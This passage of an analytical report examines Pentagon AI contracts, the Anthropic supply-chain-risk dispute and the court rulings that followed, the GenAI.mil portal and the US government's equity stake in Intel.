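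All four awards were "other transaction agreements", contracts that let agencies buy experimental technology without following most of the usual purchasing rules. The Pentagon has used such agreements for decades, so they are not an exceptional measure. They can also be worth much more than the first payment, because a company that wins one in a competition and builds a successful prototype can receive a production contract without competing again.

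### Ceilings and commitments

The $200 million was a ceiling, the most the Pentagon could pay each company without changing the agreement. At the start, the Pentagon obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 to each company, about $8 million in total against combined ceilings of $800 million.

Small first payments are common. In the same July notice, the Air Force obligated $15,000 of a $464 million contract to maintain a base in Oklahoma. But the Pentagon expected the AI companies to finish by July 2026. Breaking Defense contrasted OpenAI's short deadline with other large technology contracts, which often spread their total value over many years.

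By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had still obligated only the initial $2.0 million to OpenAI, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal contract record. By then officials had moved the end date to June 2027 and raised the award's potential value by one dollar. HigherGov's records for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase show the same initial sum, but they stop in August 2025.

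Other military bodies bought AI separately. According to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, US Cyber Command awarded OpenAI $3.5 million in October 2025 for "AI platform training" and committed the full amount at once. This was more than OpenAI had received under its much better-known contract.

The awards were small relative to most of the companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year in June 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025). The comparison below treats each award as if the Pentagon had paid it in a single year. The other revenue figures come from Anthropic, Google's parent company Alphabet, and press reports of xAI's forecast.

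| Company | Annual revenue | $200 million ceiling as a share | $2 million commitment as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion (rate in June 2025) | 2% | 0.02% |
| Anthropic | $5 billion (rate in August 2025) | 4% | 0.04% |
| Google | $350 billion (Alphabet, 2024) | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| xAI | $500 million (forecast for 2025) | 40% | 0.4% |

Only xAI could have come to depend on this money, and only if the Pentagon had spent close to the full amount. When Anthropic lost its contract in February 2026, Fortune (2026) did not consider the loss a huge blow, because Anthropic expected at least $18 billion in revenue that year.

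The sums were even smaller relative to the Pentagon's budget. It sought $961.6 billion for 2026, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026), so the four ceilings totaled about 0.08% of that. On the day of the July awards, the Navy ordered 31 sets of bomb racks, partly for Canada and Germany, for $34.4 million, more than four times what the Pentagon had committed to all four AI companies.

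Contract spending is a poor measure of the Pentagon's dependence on AI companies, though. Military staff had been using Anthropic's Claude on classified networks when the Pentagon fell out with the company in early 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was still replacing Claude in September.

### How companies changed their rules on military use

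OpenAI could not have taken its award under its rules at the end of 2023, which banned "military and warfare" uses. It removed that phrase in January 2024, saying it wanted to allow work such as cyber defence, but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. When the Pentagon award came, SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that better cyber defences would probably also help the military wage war without counting as weapons.

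Meta's licence for its Llama models, which anyone can download, also banned military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, a data company with many military customers. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted an older Llama model despite the ban.

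In the same week, Anthropic announced that it would supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. It had already allowed some agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but still prohibited weapons design and disinformation campaigns. In June 2025 it introduced Claude Gov for national security customers, a set of models that refused fewer requests involving classified material.

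Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Two of its executives argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Google had already taken on military work while the promise was in place, winning a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022.

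These changes made the 2025 awards easier, but the Trump administration did not cause most of the changes. OpenAI revised its policy nine months before President Biden signed his national security memorandum. Meta and Anthropic made their announcements within two weeks of the memorandum. That timing may reflect its push for faster purchases, although a deal with two partners usually takes more than two weeks to negotiate. Companies also had commercial reasons to follow their rivals into the defense market.

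### Executives in uniform

On 13 June 2025, three days before OpenAI's award, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief. Their new unit, Detachment 201, would advise the Army on adopting technology. The officers would serve about 120 hours a year and keep their civilian jobs.

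The Army said they would not work on projects that involved their employers or could bring them financial gain. This reduces the most obvious conflict of interest, but general advice to buy more AI would still benefit all their companies. There is no public evidence that Weil or McGrew influenced OpenAI's award, which came from the CDAO, not the Army.

Paris School scholars mostly study security professionals who move into civilian life, but here the Army brought in four civilians as part-time advisers. These advisers could carry military priorities back to their companies or commercial priorities into the Army. Four part-time appointments are weak evidence that either happened, but they gave the Army regular contact with people who decide what AI companies build.

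### Objections in 2025

Most of the criticism in Congress was about xAI. On 8 July 2025, six days before the award, its chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025) reported that a group of House Democrats considered it a risk to national defence to rely on a product that Musk might personally manipulate.

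Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in September about xAI's contract. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) quotes a former contracting official's remark that the award "came out of nowhere", although other companies had been under consideration for months. Warren asked whether Musk had discussed the contract while working in the White House earlier that year. She also asked what work xAI would do, who would be responsible if Grok failed, and what would stop Musk from using government data for his own purposes.

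The Pentagon did not answer these points in public. A spokesperson said only that it replied to members of Congress directly, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*. The official who spoke to Fortune (2025) in July said the department was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies. The contract record lists xAI's award as competitive, which counts slightly against Warren's suspicion, but does not show how officials compared the bids.

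The objections about testing applied to all four companies. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, argued that military systems have always needed independent assessments to check suppliers' claims. Some research contracts can do without one, but she thought these could not, because the Pentagon wanted to use the models for critical national security problems. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had recently cut its operational testing office, and that experts doubted whether the CDAO still had staff working on responsible AI.

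These objections apply more strongly to later use than to the prototypes. A prototype is partly a test of whether something works, and $2 million was too little to give a chatbot control over much. But the Pentagon moved from prototypes to mass use within months and published little about its test results.

### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where military personnel, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models. It started with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had also planned to include Claude, but dropped the plan after the dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use.

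GenAI.mil is cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. Staff can use ChatGPT there for tasks such as filling out travel forms, which an insurance company might also use a chatbot for. The service is therefore mostly ordinary procurement, and civilian agencies were buying the same products. The General Services Administration (GSA), which makes purchases for the whole government, announced in August that it would offer Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA, 2025), and in September that it would offer Grok for $0.42 per agency. At those prices, the companies were probably more interested in gaining users than in immediate revenue.

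Pentagon officials have given conflicting figures on how many people use GenAI.mil. On 22 September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million of about 3 million personnel had used it, and that about half a million seemed to do so almost every day. He said about 80,000 were using generative AI at the start of Trump's second term, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cited another senior official for a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. The officials may have counted different things, and neither figure measures the quality of the AI's answers.

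Mazol also planned to put frontier models on the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, was worried about computing power. "We don't have the capacity," he told the same conference. He wanted staff to use smaller models where these were good enough.

### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Its first press release named seven companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia. Oracle joined later that day, according to Breaking Defense.

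The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* allows "lawful operational use". Its stated purpose is to help troops combine data, understand a situation and make decisions, which is closer to combat than administrative tasks such as travel forms. The Pentagon also said having several suppliers would prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on one company.

The 2025 notices gave each award's value, first payment and expected end date, but the May 2026 announcement gave none of these. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full terms and whether they were the same for all eight companies. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public, and how officials checked AI-generated information about targets. She argued that "lawful" use was too weak a limit, because no law bans autonomous weapons or stops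 the military from buying bulk data about Americans.

This is evidence of securitization under the secrecy test. An ordinary military customer has good reason to hide how it uses a model in an operation, but much less reason to hide the price or the general rules for using it. Even the older contracts were hard to see in full. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records of all four 2025 deals that The Intercept sued to obtain.

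### Does buying models displace civilian oversight?

A government that relies on a company's models has a reason to protect that company. Officials might hesitate to publish bad test results for a supplier's model or to order it off the market. Anthropic had already lost its Pentagon contract when the Commerce Department forced its models off the market in June 2026. That fits this concern, but one case is not enough to show that supplying the government protects a company.

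Other evidence suggests that civilian testing and military purchasing can grow together. Four days after the Pentagon announced its classified-network agreements, the Commerce Department's centre announced new testing agreements with three of the same suppliers. Spending comparisons are inconclusive, because the Pentagon's first payments to the four companies in 2025 came to less than the centre's yearly budget of $10 million, while the contract ceilings came to 80 times that budget. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) describes significant growth in federal AI contracts. But a high military share is not new, since an earlier Brookings count put the Defense Department's share of the potential value of federal AI contracts at 95% in August 2023.

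The products would provide better evidence. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". This can be a reasonable request, since a bomb disposal team has to ask about explosives. If OpenAI met it only in a military version, the Pentagon was acting like any customer with special needs, but if OpenAI also made the public ChatGPT refuse less, a military contract would have weakened a safeguard for civilians. Outside testers could look for this by comparing the public model's refusals before and after such a contract.

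Records of decisions would also help, since they could show whether the Pentagon ever delayed a purchase because of the Commerce centre's findings, or whether anyone asked the centre to hold back a finding about a supplier. The rules attached to future contracts would be useful too. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described a proposal in October for the defense secretary to set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. It would be normal for a buyer to require reports of faults in systems the military uses, but requiring reports on a company's other models would go much further, because the Pentagon would be collecting the kind of information that Biden's order had sent to the Commerce Department.

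## Can AI companies limit how the military uses their models?

So far, AI companies can limit military use of their models only if the military agrees. Anthropic's terms banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 it refused to drop these limits, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk under two laws. A judge in California struck down one label in August 2026 as unconstitutional retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

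### The two limits

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on military use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company could not see what military users asked Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivery. By January 2026, Anthropic had also loosened its rules to let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

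The Pentagon did not at first treat the limits as a danger. While they were in force, it vetted Anthropic for 18 months, cleared it to support top-secret work and gave it one of the 2025 awards.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. Pentagon officials wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address".

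On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The Pentagon's relations with Anthropic also suffered over the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use.

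### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second implied that the military needed it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

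At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing the Pentagon and some others six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor or supplier could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred even a caterer at an Army base from using Claude.

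The formal reasons came afterwards, in a four-page justification that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote on 2 March. Hegseth signed a determination the next day, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued on 9 March but did not receive Hegseth's determination until 19 March, according to its appeals court brief (Anthropic, 2026).

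Civilian agencies followed Trump's order within days. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access to Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it.

### Two supply chain laws

According to Lawfare, Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 added a broader power, now 41 U.S.C. § 4713. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, describes the 2018 law as a shield against foreign cyber espionage.

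| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add harmful functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, add harmful functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the label blocked | Anthropic's products in military national security systems | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, whether installed by staff or contractors |
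| Where a company can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Section 3252 does not let a defense secretary bar a company from working with other agencies, or forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with it. So Hegseth's post of 27 February went well beyond the law he later cited.

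No American company had received the § 3252 label before. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the court that officials typically reserved such designations for companies from adversary countries. The Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic under its normal purchasing rules. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes the 2018 power as rarely used.

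### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that Trump and Hegseth had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252.

Much of Lin's reasoning relied on the government's own documents. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war or hide "backdoors" in it, but government lawyers backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. The government's remaining argument was a lack of trust. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also doubted that officials really feared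 sabotage, because Michael was still negotiating a contract and other agencies were soon discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. It pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years and that officials acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term. The point about timing is reasonable, but government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Lin concluded that signing would not have removed the risk they described.

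Judge Lin's ruling blocked the Pentagon's blacklist of Anthropic but did not order the Pentagon to use Claude. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon could still change suppliers by lawful means. The ruling also covered eight other agencies that had dropped Anthropic. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### The appeals ruling

Four weeks later, Anthropic lost the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252 but held that the 2018 law was broader.

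Katsas read "manipulate" as meaning to arrange or control something skilfully, for good reasons or bad. He reasoned that Anthropic could "deny" the military a function it wanted because it shapes what Claude will do through training. He said the label depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no kill switch. Katsas replied that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and could not use systems "trapped in amber".

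Katsas has a fair case on the text, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had "an adversary". His point about new versions is weaker, because Lin found that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each model before the military uses it. These tests can miss something a developer has deliberately hidden, but the Pentagon faces that problem with every supplier.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She argued that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate and deceptive subversion, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". Otherwise, any contractor that openly enforces a limit in its contract could be treated as a national security threat, and the company that replaced Anthropic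 would know this when the Pentagon made its next demand.

The courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Katsas found that he excluded Claude because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. That is a plausible reason to stop buying Claude, but it doesn't explain the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which was at issue in Lin's case but not in Katsas's.

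The D.C. Circuit was reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon from the beginning. In April it refused to suspend the label while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court comparing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military purchases during an active conflict.

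On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained what threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The full court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it overturns this one, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

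### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei wrote in a leaked staff memo, quoted in Lin's order, that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon was "safety theater". The memo suggests that OpenAI also wanted some protection, though Amodei was writing about a rival and is not a neutral source.

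The eight companies that joined the classified networks in May 2026 accepted "lawful operational use", though their unpublished contracts may contain narrower limits. Employees of two of these companies, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

### The rule against switching off a system

In June Trump extended part of the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. NSPM-11 told them to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" could block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or make major changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can use contract clauses "or other means" to do this. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to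 a year, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The rule covers what a company can do, so an agency could reject a supplier for having a remote off switch, even if the supplier had never used it. Such a rejection is easy to defend as an ordinary purchasing decision, since no air force would want a missile that its maker could turn off in flight. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a delivered model, so Claude may already meet the rule. Filters that a developer runs on its own servers are a harder case, because a filter that refuses a request does block a use.

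It is less clear whether the rule forbids a contractual limit like Anthropic's, which prohibits a use without technically preventing it. In his essay with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen thinks the rule settles who controls a system in use but leaves open who decides what the system may lawfully do.

### Was this securitization?

The original demand was ordinary procurement, because Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier, and a customer may insist on its own terms and buy elsewhere if a company refuses. To punish the refusal, however, Hegseth used two powers that Congress had created mainly to deal with spies and saboteurs, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act as well. The dispute therefore meets the test of exceptional legal powers.

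It also meets half of the test for threat language. Trump claimed that Anthropic's selfishness was putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk", so the danger he described was an American company's terms of service, not a rival country or AI itself. The audience for this claim was the courts, which split. In the appeals court, outside groups filed 15 briefs for Anthropic, whose supporters included retired senior officers and former national security officials, and one for the government. People choose whether to file such briefs, so the count is only weak evidence of wider opinion, but the briefs show that the security establishment was divided.

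A political quarrel explains the motive better than fear does. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and his officials kept working with it. A writer for Just Security warned against abusing a security power to resolve "an ideological dispute". But a quarrel can still lead to an exceptional measure. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is not limited to Anthropic, so a later defense secretary could use it against another supplier without personal hostility.

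Hegseth's ban on contractors came close to giving the military influence over models that civilians use. Anthropic expected that the ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and half or more of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers. Over a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about the label. A less wealthy company might have given in. Anthropic kept its limits, and there is no evidence that it changed the public version of Claude to please the Pentagon.

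### Who should set the limits?

The case for leaving these limits to elected officials is strong. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not a company's chief executive. If each supplier sets its own limits on military use, the country's military policy will depend on which company won the contract. People who admire Anthropic's limits might object if another supplier refused to let its model help defend Taiwan.

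Limits set by companies could also fail in an emergency. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond enforcing its usage policy, but officers could hardly wait for a company's approval during a missile attack. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

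This argument is more convincing for surveillance than for autonomous weapons. Whether the government may analyse Americans' data on a huge scale is a question about rights, and AI developers have no special authority to answer it. But Claude's developer has useful evidence about whether the model can reliably choose targets, which is partly an engineering question. The developer can warn against using Claude in conditions it cannot handle, as any manufacturer might, without claiming a veto over foreign policy.

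The argument also does not justify the blacklist. Anthropic could veto a military use only if no other company could do the work, and the Pentagon could use a different model if it found Anthropic's terms unacceptable. By May it had eight companies to choose from.

The argument is also about elected officials in general, but the "any lawful use" clause leaves most decisions to the executive. Senator Warren pointed out that current law leaves gaps on both autonomous weapons and surveillance. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised rules on autonomous weapons into law. Companies could then accept "any lawful use" knowing that legislators had voted on what it meant.

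## Why did the US government take a stake in Intel?

In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, mainly because it wanted something in return for subsidies that President Biden had promised. Officials also cited domestic chipmaking and national security. But the deal gave the military no new supplies and the government very little say in how Intel runs its business. The deal was industrial policy, though the administration used threats to get it.

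### From grants to shares

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 to bring chip factories back to the United States, and Intel won more of the Act's funding than any other company. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to give Intel about $7.9 billion for factories in four states, paid in instalments as it reached construction milestones. By the following summer Intel had received $2.2 billion.

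Intel had also won a military award, called Secure Enclave, under the same law. It pays for a special facility to make and package chips for defence and intelligence agencies, including for classified projects, according to a lawsuit by Intel shareholder Paisner (2026), *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*. The Biden administration announced the award in September 2024. Its detailed terms are secret, and Intel refused to show them to Paisner.

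On 22 August 2025, Intel agreed to give the Commerce Department shares in exchange for the unpaid money from both awards, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a report that American companies must file after major events.

| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid CHIPS Act grants | $5.695 billion | 274.583 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave payments | $3.175 billion | 158.740 million | $20.00 |
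| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.323 million | $20.47 |

The government's stake is about 9.0% of Intel's shares once the new shares are included in the total. Intel's figure of 9.9% compares the new shares with the number that existed in June 2025, before the deal.

The Commerce Department received the first 274.6 million shares on 27 August, when Intel got its $5.695 billion. A third party holds the other shares in escrow until the government makes the Secure Enclave payments. If the government never makes some of those payments, for any reason, it still gets half of the shares tied to them without paying, and Intel cancels the rest.

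The government made an immediate paper profit of $1.9 billion because it got the shares below the market price (Price and Liedtke, 2025, *Trump’s Intel deal has already given the government a $1.9 billion gain*). The stake was worth about $61 billion when Intel's share price peaked in June 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). The price then fell by more than half. *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (TechSpot, 2026) valued the stake at close to $25 billion, using the 27 November share price of $57.40. That is about $16 billion more than the government agreed to pay, though the figure includes all the shares placed in escrow.

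### Votes, warrants and dropped conditions

The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. Its shares carry votes, though Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the stake "non-voting". The Commerce Department has to cast those votes as Intel's directors recommend, except on a few matters, such as a proposal that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. Paisner objects that the directors gave themselves control of a large block of votes that they could use to keep their own jobs.

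The department could not sell any shares for the first year. Since then it has been able to sell them only through offerings spread among many buyers, so it cannot sell its whole stake to one company.

The terms that most affect Intel's strategy concern its foundry business, which runs the factories and makes chips for other companies. The government received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each for five years, but only if Intel's ownership of the foundry business falls below 51%. At the November price, the government would gain about $9 billion from using them, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

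The warrants discourage Intel from selling its factories, but they would be worth little if its share price fell below $20, which is when the company would be most tempted to sell. At the August 2025 share price, the penalty for selling was only a little over $1 billion. PC Gamer's *Intel warns its deal with the US government may be bad* relayed reports at the time that the deal would not prevent a sale.

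The Commerce Department also gave up much of its control over how Intel used the grants. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for the closing on 27 August, the department dropped the construction milestones, any workforce rules that the law did not require, and its right to a share of the cash from very profitable factories. Intel still cannot spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, expand chipmaking in certain foreign countries, or do joint research with certain foreign organisations.

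The conditions about China and other rivals therefore survived better than those about jobs and construction. This is not necessarily a sign of securitization, because Congress had written the surviving restrictions into the CHIPS Act in 2022 and the department could not simply waive them.

### How Intel came to agree

The deal began with a security complaint in early August 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton questioned Intel chief executive Lip-Bu Tan's investments in Chinese companies, some of which reportedly had ties to China's armed forces. Cotton also pointed out that Tan had run Cadence, which had just pleaded guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. On 7 August President Trump called for Tan to resign.

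Tan met Trump and Lutnick at the White House four days later. Trump later said he had asked for 10% of Intel at the meeting. In a remark quoted in Paisner's complaint, he said Tan had come in "wanting to keep his job" and "ended up giving us $10 billion".

According to court documents described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro then told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but warned of consequences he could not predict. He also suggested that Intel consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The directors did not find the financial terms attractive, but they approved the deal two days after recording their doubts.

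Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Although the government had already promised the money, getting it immediately had some value for Intel, which had lost $19 billion in 2024.

Trump probably did not really believe that Tan's Chinese investments endangered the country. Tan kept his job, and the government took shares with no information rights, which would be a strange remedy for a security threat. Trump had been just as willing to bargain over Huawei in 2019.

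### The reasons officials gave

Lutnick's case for the stake was mostly financial. He complained that Biden's grants gave taxpayers no return, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says* (2025). His complaint overlooked the government's existing claim to a share of cash from Intel's factories, a right his own department was about to give up. Shares were still a much better deal, because they gained value as soon as investors became more hopeful about Intel, while the old right paid out only if individual factories did very well.

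A White House spokesperson quoted in Modern Diplomacy's *How Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Won Trump's Backing* (2025) gave two more reasons: protecting US security and bringing chip manufacturing back to the country. Intel is the only American company that both develops and makes the most advanced processors in the United States, while Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan for its best AI chips. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of those chips to both civilian data centres and the military.

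But the government already had a plan for this, and the new deal did not obviously improve it. Secure Enclave provided about 36% of the money for the stake, and Intel still had to supply the Defense Department on the same terms as before. Lutnick's department also released the other grants without requiring Intel to finish its factories, although Tan had said a month earlier that he was slowing construction in Ohio. Analysts thought the money would not be enough to make Intel's foundry business flourish, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *Intel's New Funding Came From Already-Awarded Grants. So What Happens Next?*

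The administration's treatment of Intel's competitors also fits industrial policy, because chipmakers could in effect satisfy the government by building US factories instead of giving it equity. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Won’t Seek Equity From Chipmakers With US Investment Plans* (2025) quotes an unnamed official as saying that companies increasing their US investments, such as Taiwan's TSMC and the memory maker Micron, would not have to offer shares.

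### Can the government turn grants into shares?

Paisner is suing Intel's directors and the Commerce Department on the company's behalf. He argues that the CHIPS Act allows grants and loan guarantees but not shareholdings, and that only Congress can authorise the government to become part-owner of a listed company. He also argues that Intel got nothing of value in return, because the government already owed it the money. Trump boasted that the country had paid nothing for the shares.

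The Justice Department replies that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement, according to TechSpot. But when Intel signed, it warned investors that a court or Congress could later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

Laura Taylor-Kale, who ran industrial policy at the Pentagon under Biden, gives a reason to doubt the Justice Department. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026) points out that Congress has explicitly authorized a few agencies, including the Small Business Administration, to hold shares, which suggests that Congress says so when it wants an agency to invest. She thinks public shareholdings could secure supplies that markets neglect, such as rare earth magnets, but wants Congress to write clear rules for them.

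The case moved from a Delaware state court to federal court in April 2026, and both Intel and the government asked the judge to dismiss it in May, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). The judge scheduled a hearing for 10 December.

### Other stakes and the China chip sales

By July 2026 the administration had made about 30 such deals, according to Taylor-Kale. The Pentagon had also set up an Economic Defense Unit, nicknamed "Deal Team Six", to arrange investments worth up to $200 billion. The terms of the best-known deals varied widely.

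| Deal | What the government got | What the company got |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel, June 2025 | A "golden share" with vetoes over matters such as moving the headquarters | Approval of its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel |
| MP Materials, July 2025 | $400 million of preferred shares, plus warrants, for the Pentagon | A ten-year minimum price for its rare earths and guaranteed buyers for magnets from a new factory |
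| Nvidia and AMD, August 2025 | 15% of revenue from selling certain AI chips to China | Export licences |
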